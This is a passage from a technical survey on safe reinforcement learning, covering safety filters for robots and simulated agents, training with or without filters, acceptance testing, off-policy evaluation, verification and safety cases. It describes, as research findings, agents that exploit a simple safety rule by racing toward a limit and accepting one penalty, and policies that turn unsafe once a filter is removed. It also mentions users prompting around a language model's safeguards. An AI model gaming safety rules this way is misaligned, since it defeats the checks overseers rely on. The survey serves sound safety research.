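The best evidence from physical hardware comes from Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*. They protect diffusion policies, which learn from human demonstrations and produce a sequence of actions by gradually refining random noise. Their filter, PACS, never changes the robot's path, only its speed:

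1. It turns the policy's next few actions into a smooth path.
2. At every safety step, up to 1,000 times a second, it checks whether the robot could continue briefly and then stop along that path before a person could reach it, or slow down enough for contact to be harmless.
3. If the check fails, the robot follows the last stopping motion that passed.

PACS keeps a robot arm on its path, which keeps it close to the situations in its demonstrations, while a barrier function may push the arm sideways, away from a person's hand. When an arm sorted blocks beside a person, it succeeded in 80% of trials with PACS and 43% with a barrier function.

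Across three tasks with a physical arm and two types of policy, success averaged 80% with the PACS filter and 79% without it, from 30 trials per combination. The arm broke the safety requirement 56% of the time without the filter and never with it. In simulation, however, connecting the policy to the filter's motion planner lowered the average success rate from 91% to 70%, even with the safety checks off.

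PACS doesn't need a model of the policy or the task, but it does need a model of the arm, measured positions of nearby people and objects with a known maximum error, and a limit on how fast they can move. Römer and colleagues chose policies that observe the arm's position but not its speed, so their observations stay normal when the arm slows. A purchased policy that does observe speed might react unpredictably to the braking. If the path leads through a stationary box, the arm will stop in front of it and stay there.

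## Training inside the filter or attaching it afterwards

A user can put a filter in front of a policy before training starts or after it ends. If the filter is correct, the machine is equally safe either way, but the policy behaves differently because only a policy that trains with the filter can learn what happens when the filter blocks an action.

### A filter need not cost performance

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, by Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, sets out to disprove the common belief that a filter limits how well a policy can do its task. The goal is the highest expected return among policies that avoid failure with probability 1. The theorem assumes a perfect filter, which replaces every unsafe action with a safe one and never changes a safe action. An action counts as safe if it is certain to keep the system in the largest possible safe set.

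The agent trains with the filter as part of its environment, as in the wrapper by Hunt and colleagues. The theorem has three parts:

- No run leaves the safe set, however badly the agent is doing.
- An algorithm that provably converges on ordinary problems also converges on the filtered one.
- If a policy's return is within ε of the best possible in the filtered task, the policy and filter together are within ε of the best policy that never fails.

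The third part follows from a simple equality. Let F(s, a) be the action that the filter carries out when the policy proposes a, and let Q be the value of carrying out an action. Then

$$\max_{a \in \mathcal{A}} Q\big(s, F(s,a)\big) = \max_{a \in \mathcal{A}_{\text{safe}}(s)} Q(s,a)$$

Suppose the cart is near the wall, where coasting is worth 5, braking is worth 4, and the filter turns acceleration into braking. An agent behind the filter has three actions, worth 5, 4 and 4. An agent restricted to safe actions has two, worth 5 and 4. The best action is worth 5 for both agents. Their best actions are equally valuable in every other state too, so the two tasks have the same optimal values.

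Hunt and colleagues proved a similar result, but their comparison covered only policies their own check would accept. Oh and colleagues compare the filtered agent with every policy that never fails, so their filter has to allow every safe action. If a filter is sound but too cautious, the same argument shows that training still leads to the best policy the filter accepts. For example, a cart whose filter assumes worn brakes can learn to drive as well as that assumption allows.

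The theorem depends on these assumptions:

- A perfect filter exists. For most machines, nobody can compute the largest safe set exactly.
- The environment, the reward and the filter don't change over time, and rewards are bounded.
- Every training run starts in the safe set.
- The same filter stays on after deployment.

The learning algorithm must also converge. Q-learning, the method behind DQN, provably converges when it stores a separate value for every state and action, but PPO with a large neural network has no such general guarantee. The theorem therefore shows that the best safe policy remains available under a perfect filter, but not that PPO will find it.

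### A car that can always stop

Oh and colleagues tested the idea with SAC on two Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with five seeds per method. In one task, a simulated car drives to a goal inside a square wall and must avoid four pillars. In the other, it earns reward for driving fast along a circle without crossing the surrounding wall.

They compared two filters, both built on a learned fallback policy. The value-based filter used a network's estimate of whether the situation was safe. The rollout-based filter worked like model predictive shielding. It accepted an action only if the fallback policy then brought the car almost to a halt within 100 simulated steps.

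With the rollout-based filter, the car had no violations on either task. With the value-based filter it had some, though fewer than with plain SAC or the constrained algorithm CPO. The rollout-based filter worked because the walls and pillars don't move, so a stopped car stays safe indefinitely. A delivery robot among cyclists has no equally safe stop. The filter blocks any action after which the learned fallback policy fails to stop the car in simulation, so a poor fallback policy makes the filter more cautious but no less safe. The simulation does have to match what the car then does, which is easy when the car is itself simulated.

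Both filtered agents matched or exceeded the returns of plain SAC and CPO. On the circle task, the agent with the rollout-based filter learned fastest and had the highest return. Oh and colleagues suggest that fast driving there often leads to the wall, so the filter prevents many useless attempts.

The violation counts cover 100,000 steps of training on the goal task and 150,000 on the circle task. The fallback policy had already trained for 2 million steps, and the counts leave out any crashes during that time.

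### What the agent should learn from an override

When the cart's policy proposes acceleration and the filter brakes instead, the agent can store either "accelerate" or "brake" for learning, along with the result of braking. If it stores "accelerate", it can also subtract a penalty from the reward.

Krasowski and colleagues earlier compared these options on two control tasks, balancing a pendulum and steadying a drone that flies in a vertical plane. They ran TD3, SAC, DQN, PPO with continuous actions and PPO with discrete actions, using ten seeds for each. The filtered agents never violated the limits, while the unfiltered agents kept violating them even after their learning had levelled off.

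On the drone task, replacing an unsafe action with a random verified one gave a higher average reward than projection or masking, and it changed fewer actions than projection. With both replacement and projection, training with the penalty gave the highest reward and the fewest interventions. Agents trained this way also got more reward than the average unfiltered agent.

Storing the safe action helped with projection but made replacement worse, especially for PPO. PPO is supposed to learn from actions chosen by its current policy, but a random replacement may be an action that policy would almost never choose. Krasowski and colleagues therefore recommend using the penalty where possible, and storing the safe action only with algorithms such as SAC or DQN.

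Both tasks reward an agent for staying near one position, which is also the safest place, so the penalty and the reward rarely conflict. *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Thumm, Pelat and Althoff, 2023) found the penalty much harder to use in a task where a PPO agent had to reach buttons while avoiding moving obstacles. A penalty of 0.01 per intervention did not change how often the filter intervened. With a penalty of 0.1, the agent learned to avoid interventions above all else, and its reward fell drastically. As with the delivery robot, the right penalty depends on how much reward the agent can earn near danger.

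The size of the correction offers a less arbitrary scale. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, train the agent on

$$r - \alpha\, \|a - \tilde{a}\|^2$$

where a is the proposed action, ã is the one the filter carries out, and α is a weight. A small correction then costs little, and the agent gets a warning before any violation happens. They found that this form worked best in their drone experiments. It still depends on the filter, however. If the cart proposes 2 m/s² and projection reduces it to 1.63, the penalty is about 0.14α. If replacement orders full braking instead, the same proposal costs 16α.

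They also use the filter to choose starting states. A drone can start within its limits but be moving too fast to stay there, so the agent would learn from a run that was bound to break them. Their method draws a random starting state, checks whether the filter can find a safe plan from it, and draws again if not.

*Learning When to Act* (2026) provides more evidence that training with a filter and penalty can improve performance. Its controllers also choose how long to wait before the next control update, and longer waits reduce communication. Without the filter and penalty, the average wait fell from 0.385 to 0.266 seconds on a pendulum and from 0.308 to 0.167 seconds on a cart that balances a pole. The experiment removed both at once, so it doesn't show which one helped.

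Thumm and colleagues propose an alternative to the penalty. Their filter checks the robot several times during each action, so a person who moves can trigger an emergency stop halfway through. They added another check before each action. It tests the whole action, followed by a stop, against everywhere the person could be in that time. If the action fails this check, the robot tries a random alternative or aims for a nearby point it can reach safely.

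In a simulated task with a robot arm working near a person, the emergency controller stepped in on 2.5% of steps without the early check. Either version of the check reduced this to about 0.25%, with little or no loss of reward. On the navigation tasks, random alternatives helped less because the search often found no acceptable action. The early check acts only after the policy proposes an action, so a user could add it to a finished policy, but Thumm and colleagues trained their agents with it in place.

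### Adding a filter to a finished policy

A policy that has never trained with a filter keeps proposing the actions that worked without one. Near a limit, it may propose a move towards danger at every step, which the filter then has to correct. Engineers call the resulting jerky motion chattering, as when the cart brakes, accelerates and brakes again.

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues showed the effect on a small physical drone. A PPO controller trained without the filter followed its path poorly once they switched the filter on. One trained with the filter, using α = 1, flew more smoothly and followed the path better.

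Wu, Yang and colleagues made a larger comparison in *Turning Safety into Competence*, published in September 2026. Two simulated four-legged robots play a game in which each tries to reach the other's end of a small field. In another version, one robot attacks and the other defends until time runs out. A robot loses immediately if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision.

The S2C method first trains a filter against an opponent that tries to make the robot fail. It then uses a version of PPO to train the playing policy with that filter in place. S2C doesn't penalize the policy for overrides or give it a description of the filter. But an override can spoil an attack, so the policy still has a reason to avoid triggering unnecessary ones.

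For comparison, they trained policies by four other methods and tested each with and without the S2C filter. The table gives the percentage of games won, followed by the percentage without a safety violation.

| Training method | Attack and defence, no filter | Attack and defence, filter added | Equal roles, no filter | Equal roles, filter added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End the run at a violation | 68.1 / 69.7 | 46.0 / 69.1 | 56.0 / 84.2 | 51.3 / 87.6 |
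| Penalty for violations | 51.4 / 68.9 | 41.6 / 76.6 | 52.8 / 75.9 | 53.5 / 89.2 |
| CPO | 22.3 / 46.9 | 30.6 / 71.4 | 37.6 / 65.3 | 40.5 / 84.3 |
| PPO with a Lagrange multiplier | 63.0 / 67.6 | 49.5 / 75.7 | 37.2 / 69.1 | 44.6 / 91.5 |
| S2C, trained with the filter | – | 77.5 / 87.9 | – | 76.5 / 90.0 |

The added filter improved safety in seven of the eight cases, but its effect on winning was mixed. CPO won more games with the filter, probably because it had been losing so many through violations. In the attack-and-defence game, the other three methods won fewer. For the policy whose training runs stopped at a violation, the win rate fell by 22 percentage points and safety did not improve.

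That last result suggests that a learned filter can't be relied on to protect whatever policy it is attached to. With the same filter, S2C's own policy was safe in 87.9% of games and this one in 69.1%. A correct model-based filter protects every policy equally, but a learned filter can make more mistakes in the situations that a particular policy creates. Even S2C broke the rules in at least one game in ten, so its filter falls well short of the perfect one its theory assumes. Wu and colleagues leave the theory for imperfect filters as an open problem.

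The comparison slightly favours S2C, which learned with the help of a separately trained filter. Win rates also varied a lot between training runs for some of the other methods. In tests against a person, a physical robot with S2C scored in seven of ten attacks, compared with five for the best alternative. The alternatives had no filter in these tests, so the tests don't measure the effect of adding one after training.

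A filter attached after training can also have almost no effect on performance, as with PACS, which only slows a robot arm along its planned path. But in the touchdown game, an opponent can take advantage of every hesitation.

A user with a finished policy can find out which case applies by running it behind the filter in simulation and recording the intervention rate, the share of steps at which the filter changes the agent's action. Krasowski and colleagues found that a lower rate often went with a higher reward. If the rate is low and the policy still does the task well, retraining would add little. If the filter intervenes constantly, the obvious next step is to train the policy further with the filter on. Wu and colleagues didn't test this with their four other policies.

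### Taking the filter away

The cart example also shows why removing a filter after training can be dangerous. Near the wall, proposing acceleration and proposing braking have the same result, because the filter brakes either way. Without a penalty, training does not favor braking. The agent can therefore reach the best possible return in training and still drive into the wall once the filter is removed.

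In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues measured how often this happens. They trained 880 agents with PPO or SAC, using ten seeds for each set-up, and tested each finished agent 100 times with the safety filter, which they call run time assurance, and 100 times without it.

One task was to keep a pendulum upright. In the others, a spacecraft started 100 to 150 m from another craft and had to come within 20 m of it at no more than 0.2 m/s. The filter enforced a speed limit that became stricter as the craft got closer. The table gives success rates for PPO agents trained with a filter that switches to a backup controller.

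| Task | Penalty for interventions | Filter on | Filter off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | No | 100% | 100% |
| Pendulum | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| Docking in two dimensions | No | 92% | 34% |
| Docking in two dimensions | Yes | 73% | 46% |
| Docking in three dimensions | No | 50% | 44% |
| Docking in three dimensions | Yes | 89% | 92% |

On the two-dimensional task, agents trained without a penalty depended on the filter for most of their success. A penalty reduced this dependence but didn't remove it. The random seed largely determined whether an agent became dependent, and dependence was more common with PPO than with SAC. Each row of the table covers only ten agents, so a single agent that always fails lowers the success rate by ten percentage points, and small differences mean little.

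For a policy that will operate without a filter, the most reliable choice was to train without one and penalise violations directly, which is reasonable in a simulator. If training has to be safe, Hamilton and colleagues recommend using a filter during training and penalising the policy when the filter intervenes.

They also found that agents learned more with filters that switch to a backup controller at the last moment than with filters that make small corrections earlier, probably because the agent gets to try more of its own actions before the filter intervenes. This fits Krasowski and colleagues' finding that replacement worked better than projection.

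Hamilton and colleagues are sceptical of many published comparisons between filtered and unfiltered agents. When they tried to replicate earlier studies, they found that some had given only the filtered agents easier starting positions or better-tuned settings. Others had made the unfiltered agents learn to carry on after a crash that would have ended the run in reality. Once they corrected for these differences, almost all the advantages of the safe methods disappeared. Choosing safe starting positions, as Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues do, is sensible in practice, but a fair comparison has to give the unfiltered agent the same positions.

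### Learning to do without the filter

Sometimes the filter can't be used after training, for example because it needs a planner that is too slow for the deployed system, or a supervisor who is present only during training. Wagener, Boots and Cheng proposed SAILR for this situation in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*.

SAILR needs a backup policy μ and an estimate Q̄(s, a) of the risk of failure if the agent takes action a and the backup policy then takes over. It intervenes when

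$$\bar{Q}(s,a) - \bar{Q}(s,\mu) > \eta$$

The rule allows the proposed action if its risk exceeds that of the backup policy by no more than a small margin η. In a state where switching to the backup policy wouldn't help, the rule lets the agent explore.

When the rule intervenes, the backup policy takes the real machine to safety, but the agent's training data record the run as ending at the rejected action with a reward of −1. The agent therefore never learns that the backup policy will rescue it. Near the wall, accelerating and braking no longer look the same to the agent, because accelerating ends the run and the agent loses all the reward that would have followed.

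The guarantee covers the finished policy without the filter. Ignoring a cap on the middle term, its discounted probability of failure is at most

$$\bar{Q}_0 + \frac{\sigma + \eta}{1-\gamma} + \varepsilon$$

where $\bar{Q}_0$ is the estimated risk of the backup policy from the starting state. The number σ measures how far the risk estimates fall short of being cautious. It is zero if the estimate for each action is at least as high as the discounted average risk of the states that follow. The last term, ε, is the gap between the return of the trained policy and the best possible return in the modified task.

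These conditions differ from those of Oh and colleagues' theorem. The backup policy must be safe from the start of a run but need not be safe from every state. Failure must be permanent, with no reward afterwards. The rule must leave at least one acceptable action in every state where it can intervene.

The size of ε is the biggest difficulty. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.99, a return can be as high as 100. A policy that falls short of the best return by only 1 is very good by ordinary standards, but it adds 1 to the bound on the failure probability, so the guarantee becomes meaningless. To add no more than one percentage point to the bound, the policy must come within 0.01 of the best return. A larger penalty for interventions weakens this requirement, because the proof divides ε by the penalty. But it also loosens the guarantee on reward if the best policy for the original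 task would sometimes trigger the rule.

Wagener and colleagues tested SAILR with PPO on a point robot that had to circle within a narrow region and on a simulated running cheetah that had to keep one part of its body within a range of heights. On the cheetah task, SAILR had orders of magnitude fewer violations during training than constrained algorithms such as CPO, and its final policies earned returns comparable to CPO's.

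The two rules tested on the cheetah differed greatly in how safe the trained policies were without them. One rule planned several steps ahead, and policies trained with it stayed consistently safe after it was removed. The other checked only the predicted height after the next action. It prevented every violation during training, but the policies trained with it were consistently unsafe once it was removed.

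Wagener and colleagues think the simple rule sometimes left the agent with no acceptable action. A cart with a one-step rule would have the same problem. If it earns reward for speed, it can race towards the wall until every action triggers an intervention, then take a single penalty of −1 after collecting plenty of reward. The rule prevents a crash each time during training, so a perfect safety record with the filter on is no evidence that the policy is safe with it off.

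## Testing a finished policy before release

An acceptance test determines, with a stated level of confidence, whether an operator may deploy a finished policy. It examines the policy's behaviour or network, so it works the same way whether the policy came from PPO, SAC or a human programmer. The test should use the same set-up as deployment, including any safety filter.

### Counting failures in trial runs

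The simplest test is to run the policy many times and count the episodes with a violation. If the true failure rate is p and the episodes are independent, the probability of n episodes without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on p is the rate at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 1,000 episodes without a failure, the bound on the failure rate is about 0.3%. One failure in those episodes would raise it to about 0.47%. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 episodes without a failure. If each episode is a 20-minute delivery, one robot would have to drive continuously for more than eleven years, so tests on this scale usually run in simulators. The doubts that the MANIGUARD results raised about simulated violation rates apply to these tests too.

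Good policies can fail such a test. To show that a policy crashes at most once in 1,000 trips, the delivery company needs about 3,000 trips without a crash. A policy that crashes once in 10,000 trips, a tenth of the allowed rate, still has a 26% chance of crashing during the test.

Bad policies can also pass if engineers test enough of them. Suppose they test 20 policies that all crash at exactly the maximum allowed rate. Each has a 5% chance of passing, so the chance that at least one passes is 64%.

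A robot that never leaves the depot would pass a test that only checks for crashes. *SMC-ES* (2026) therefore counts a run as a failure if the policy breaks a safety constraint or earns less reward than a declared minimum. After 1,000 runs without a failure, the method bounds the probability of failure at 0.3%, with 95% confidence.

A budget on average cost is harder to test because one very bad episode can outweigh hundreds of good ones. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound, uses only the average cost, the number of episodes and the range of possible costs. If an episode can cost up to 1,000, then after 1,000 episodes with no cost at all, the inequality still allows a true average of 39, well above a budget of 25. Counting the episodes that have any cost gives a tighter bound. At most 0.3% of episodes have a cost, and none costs more than 1,000, so the average is at most 3.

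### Using another policy's logs

When trial runs are too dangerous or expensive, engineers can use the records of an old policy to estimate how a new one would behave. This is called off-policy evaluation, and its basic tool is importance weighting.

Suppose the delivery robot's old policy takes the fast route on 20% of trips, and the new policy would take it on 50%. In 1,000 logged trips, the robot took the fast route 200 times and crashed twice, both times on that route. The new policy is 2.5 times as likely to choose the fast route, so each fast-route trip counts as 2.5 trips. Each safe-route trip counts as 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 trips. The estimated crash rate for the new policy is 2 × 2.5/1,000 = 0.5%, compared with 0.2% for the old one.

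When an episode has T decisions, its weight is the product of the ratios for all of them:

$$w = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

If a trip involves 20 such choices of route, a typical logged trip has 4 fast and 16 safe stretches and a weight of about 0.02. A trip with 20 fast stretches has a weight of 91 million. The expected weight is always 1, but the expected squared weight grows by 56% with each choice and exceeds 7,500 after 20. The estimate then depends on a few rare trips, which the log may not contain. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) cites a result that the data needed for methods of this kind grow exponentially with episode length.

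*High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) shows how loose a lower bound on a policy's average return can be, using a simple simulated driving problem with 20 steps and returns scaled between 0 and 1. Over 100,000 runs, the weighted returns averaged 0.191 and the largest was 316, but in principle one could reach about 2.5 billion. Hoeffding's inequality depends on that maximum, so it gave a 95% lower bound of about −5.8 million on a quantity that can't be negative. The paper's method caps every weighted return at a threshold. Capping can only lower the average, so a lower bound on the capped average is also a lower bound on the true one. This bound was 0.154, close enough to the estimate of 0.191 to be useful.

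Capping and gaps in the log both make the estimate too low, which is unsafe when the estimate is a crash rate. If the old policy never took the fast route, the log contains no crashes there, and the estimated crash rate is zero whatever the new policy does. The user should instead score each safe trip as 1 and each crash as 0, then calculate a lower bound on the share of safe trips, so that trips missing from the log count against the new policy.

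The method also needs the probability with which the old policy chose each logged action. PPO and SAC policies sample their actions during training, so these probabilities are available if someone recorded them. If a controller always takes the same action in the same situation, its logs contain no evidence about the alternatives.

Small improvements can take a lot of data to confirm. In a simulator built from a company's website records, a new policy for choosing advertisements raised the click rate from about 0.38% to 0.43%. Thomas and colleagues needed about 2 million logged sequences to show with 95% confidence that it was better. This was feasible for a website with several hundred thousand visitors a day, but few robot fleets could collect data that quickly. Thomas and Brunskill's *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* later introduced an estimator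 whose mean squared error was often orders of magnitude lower than that of earlier methods. Lower error helps in choosing between policies, but it does not provide a confidence bound on a new policy's performance.

### Tests that can end with "no solution found"

Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, turned these bounds into an acceptance test:

1. Set aside four-fifths of the logged episodes for the test.
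2. Use the remaining fifth to find one candidate policy. Any algorithm that learns from stored data can do this.
3. Calculate a lower bound on the candidate's performance from the episodes set aside.
4. If the bound reaches the required level, return the candidate. Otherwise, return "no solution found".

Splitting the data prevents testing 20 policies until one passes, because the test data are not used to choose the candidate. On the driving problem, the strictest version found an acceptable improvement with 900 episodes, while a version with an approximate bound needed as few as 50. Every version returned a bad policy less than 0.6% of the time, although the test allowed 5%.

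In that test, a bad policy is one that earns too little reward. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, extended the idea to other kinds of harm. They call an algorithm Seldonian, after a fictional character, if it satisfies

$$\Pr\big(g(\pi_D) \le 0\big) \ge 1-\delta$$

Here D is the data, $\pi_D$ is the policy that the algorithm returns when given D, and g measures undesirable behaviour and is positive when the policy is unacceptable. The user must be able to recognise the harm in a record of events but doesn't need to know how often any policy would cause it.

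Researchers tested a Seldonian algorithm on a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes. The policy calculated how much insulin to inject before a meal, and too much would cause dangerously low blood sugar. A standard algorithm often proposed policies that made low blood sugar more common, even though its reward penalized low blood sugar. The Seldonian algorithm never proposed such a policy in 200 trials, and it could improve on the original treatment with one to five months of data.

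With δ at 5%, the algorithm returns an unacceptable policy in at most 5% of attempts, but a larger share of the policies that pass may be unacceptable. Suppose 90 of 100 candidates are bad and each has the full 5% chance of passing, while half of the ten good ones pass. About 4.5 bad policies and 5 good ones pass, so nearly half of those that pass are bad. An operator with a poor training method should therefore require much more than 95% confidence.

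"No solution found" is a useful result when an acceptable policy is already in place. The clinic can keep its old insulin rule, but a company with a new delivery robot may have nothing to fall back on. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017) acknowledges that an algorithm that always returns "no solution found" meets the definition. The test protects the user from bad policies, but producing a policy that passes requires good training and enough data.

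*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) applied the same test to small language models. A learned cost model scored the harmfulness of each response, and the test bounded the average score on prompts held back from training. With δ at 10%, the procedure returned no unsafe model in 30 attempts. By the rule for clean records, this puts the error rate below 9.5%, so the experiment only just supports the 10% limit. The guarantee also applies only to the cost model's scores, so it doesn't cover harm that those scores fail to reflect.

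### Keeping to the old policy where data are scarce

Safe policy improvement uses the log to build a new policy that is unlikely to be much worse than the old one. If ζ is the loss in return that the user will tolerate, the requirement is

$$\Pr\big(J(\pi_{\text{new}}) \ge J(\pi_{\text{old}}) - \zeta\big) \ge 1-\delta$$

One way to meet the safety requirement is to demand enough records of every action in every state. For a 25-cell grid with four actions, the formula that Laroche and colleagues start from requires about 8 million records of each action in each cell. This assumes a discount factor of 0.95, 95% confidence and a tolerated loss of a tenth of the largest possible return.

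The SPIBB method copies the old policy's probability for any action that has too few records. Suppose that at one junction the old policy turns left 50% of the time, goes straight 30% and turns right 20%. The log contains 400 left turns, 250 trips straight on and only 3 right turns, and the user has set a threshold of 20 records. The new policy keeps turning right 20% of the time, because 3 records are too few to judge whether that should change. It puts the remaining 80% on whichever of the two well-recorded actions looks better.

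*Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (Engelen, Pérez and Suilen, 2025) reports that the theoretical threshold is still so high that practitioners often set it by hand. The paper's method pools records when the user knows that the same probability applies in several places, such as the chance of slipping in every cell of an icy grid. This and two other techniques reduced the data needed by several orders of magnitude. Most methods with a guarantee still require a finite list of states and actions. Laroche and colleagues built a version for DQN that estimates how familiar each situation is, but it changes DQN's learning update.

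The old policy can come from people instead of a computer program. *Safe Online and Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Simão, 2023) proves guarantees for cases in which people made the recorded decisions and the algorithm has to estimate their policy from the data.

The name "safe policy improvement" is misleading because "safe" here refers to return. If the delivery robot's old policy always takes the safe route and the new one always takes the fast route, the change counts as a safe policy improvement because the return rises from 0.4 to 0.5, even though the crash rate rises from zero to 1%. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) addresses this problem by adding a shield built from the same log and a list of unsafe states. A user could also apply a Seldonian test to the crash rate.

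### Scenario bounds for plain PPO

*Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* (Prashant and Easwaran, June 2026) presents a method that samples complete runs of a policy and needs no model of the environment. From 1,000 runs, it calculates lower and upper bounds on the probability of a violation. It also fits two boundaries, one strict and one generous, around the states from which the policy behaves safely. Safety is uncertain for states between the boundaries, so the method trains the policy further from starting positions that tend to lead to them.

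The researchers trained the default PPO from a popular software library on camera images for 100,000 episodes, then continued for another 100,000 with either plain PPO or their own method. The table gives the bounds at 99.9% confidence.

| Task | After the first 100,000 episodes | After more plain PPO | After their method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot | 11% to 41% | 20% to 45% | 9% to 18% |
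| Cart balancing a pole | 21% to 48% | 21% to 43% | 10% to 15% |

More PPO training raised the four-legged robot's average reward from 0.62 to 0.81, on a scale from 0 to 1, but did not improve its safety bounds. Even the lowest figures in the table would be unacceptable for a machine near people.

Counting violations gives a more precise estimate of the failure rate than the scenario method does. If 250 of 1,000 runs ended in a violation, an ordinary 99.9% confidence interval would run from about 21% to 30%. The scenario method is more useful for finding where a policy is weak.

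The printed formula for the bounds also gives values that are too low. With no violations and a boundary described by two parameters, it gives 0.47%, while the theorem from which Prashant and Easwaran derive it gives 0.92%. The gap could be larger for boundaries with many parameters, so a user should calculate the bound from the theorem.

### What a proof about the network can cover

Formal verification covers every situation in a specified region, while trial runs only sample situations. The user gives a verification tool the trained network, a range for each input and a condition on the output. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) gives the example of a robot with an obstacle directly ahead. The condition is that the network never chooses "forward" when the sensor readings are within a set distance of the expected ones.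 The tool proves this, finds readings that violate it, or runs out of time.

A very small network shows how such a proof works. Its input is the distance d to an obstacle, between 0.4 and 0.6 m, and the robot moves forward if the following score is positive:

$$\max(0, d) - \max(0, d - 0.2) - 0.27$$

The true score is −0.07 throughout the range, so the robot never moves forward. A tool that bounds each term separately finds that the first is at most 0.6 and the second at least 0.2, which gives an upper bound of 0.13 on the score, too high to rule out moving forward. Splitting the range in half lowers the bound to 0.03, and splitting it into four lowers it to −0.02, which completes the proof. But a robot with 20 distance sensors, each with its range split into four, would need about a trillion checks. Modern tools use tighter bounds and better-chosen splits, but the problem is NP-hard, and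 the work required still grows exponentially in the worst case.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the current tools. The competition's benchmarks ranged from aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 neurons to VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million parameters. Size alone is a poor guide to difficulty, because a typical problem for an image classifier covers only one picture and slight changes to it. Many PPO policies that read sensors directly have only two layers of 64 neurons, so it is realistic to prove properties of their single decisions. Policies that use camera images are much harder to verify, partly because "every image that contains a cyclist" is hard to describe as a range of pixel values. Ladner and colleagues write that verification "remains an open problem".

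The rules for checking counterexamples also had to be tightened because computers round numbers. A result very close to the limit can change depending on which software runs the network, so a user should leave some margin in the condition.

A proof about single decisions doesn't show that a whole run is safe. Suppose a tool proves that the cart's policy always brakes fully within 4 m of the wall. That is enough at 4 m/s, but at 5 m/s the cart needs 6.25 m to stop. To prove that no run ends in a crash, the tool also needs a model of the cart and must track the set of possible states from step to step. It slightly overestimates the size of this set at each step. If each step makes the set 10% wider, it is 117 times as wide after 50 steps. Only three of the methods in Marzari and colleagues' comparison cover more than one step.

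### When conditions or the policy change

| Evidence | If conditions change | If the policy keeps learning |
|---|---|---|
| Trial runs and scenario bounds | The failure rate applies only to the mix of conditions in the test | The result describes an earlier version |
| Tests on logged data | The recorded outcomes may no longer be typical | Each new version needs a test, and the chance of a mistake adds up |
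| Safe policy improvement | The old policy may be a bad fallback too | Each update may lose up to ζ, so small losses can accumulate |
| Proof about the network | The proof covers every input in its range, however common, but none outside it | Any change to the network requires a new proof |

Suppose 100 of the delivery robot's 1,000 clean trips took place on ice. The full set of trips puts the overall crash rate below 0.3%, but the 100 icy trips only put the crash rate on ice below 3%. In a winter when every street is icy, the 3% bound is the one that applies. An engineer can test each condition separately, but this takes many more trips. The assumption that the sampled runs represent deployment, which Prashant and Easwaran call trivial, is the one most likely to fail on a public street. Chittepu and colleagues warn that their guarantee weakens if users start writing different prompts, for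 instance to get around the model's safeguards.

For a policy that keeps learning, *High Confidence Policy Improvement* proposes repeating the test at every update. The paper originally stated that the probability of accepting at least one bad policy over k updates was at most 2δ. Thomas (2017), in *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015*, corrected this to kδ. With δ at 5%, this bound reaches 100% after 20 updates and no longer guarantees anything. To keep the total risk at 5% for a year of daily updates, each test would need a δ of about 0.014% and far more data. Freezing the policy between occasional, well-tested releases needs much less data.

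### Safety cases

No single test covers everything an operator needs to know. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power have long used safety cases. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes their usual structure as claims, evidence, and arguments that explain why the evidence supports each claim.

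For the delivery robot, the main claim might be that it is acceptably safe on the streets of one town at up to 10 km/h. Part of the case could look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | Why the evidence supports the claim |
|---|---|---|
| It crashes on at most one trip in 1,000 | 3,000 trial trips without a crash | The bound for clean records, if the trips are independent |
| The trial trips were typical | Records of routes, weather and traffic | They match the planned deliveries |
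| It never drives at an obstacle directly ahead | A proof about the network | The proof covers the sensors' full range of error |
| The robot on the street runs the policy that passed | A digital fingerprint of the network file | Any change to the file changes the fingerprint |

Writing the case down exposes claims that have no evidence. Many teams could fill in the first row of this table, but the second is often harder. A written case also helps a reviewer spot evidence that is less independent than it looks. If the trial trips took place in a simulator, and a proof about whole runs used the simulator's model of the brakes, worn brakes would invalidate both.

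Lee and colleagues argue that traditional safety cases depend on the system staying the same after approval. AI systems often change, and a supplier may update a model without telling the company that uses it. Lee and colleagues propose versioned cases that link each claim to current measurements, so that an update or a worrying measurement reopens the claims it affects. For a frozen PPO policy on one type of robot, the traditional approach still fits fairly well, as long as someone keeps checking that the streets resemble those in the test.

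## Safeguards on systems already in use

Engineers have used learned policies to cool large buildings, steer balloons through the stratosphere and fly a fighter jet. Each machine could already operate without the learned policy, and people who knew the machine set the limits. Language models reach far more people, but their developers had no comparable system to fall back on.

### Cooling two commercial sites

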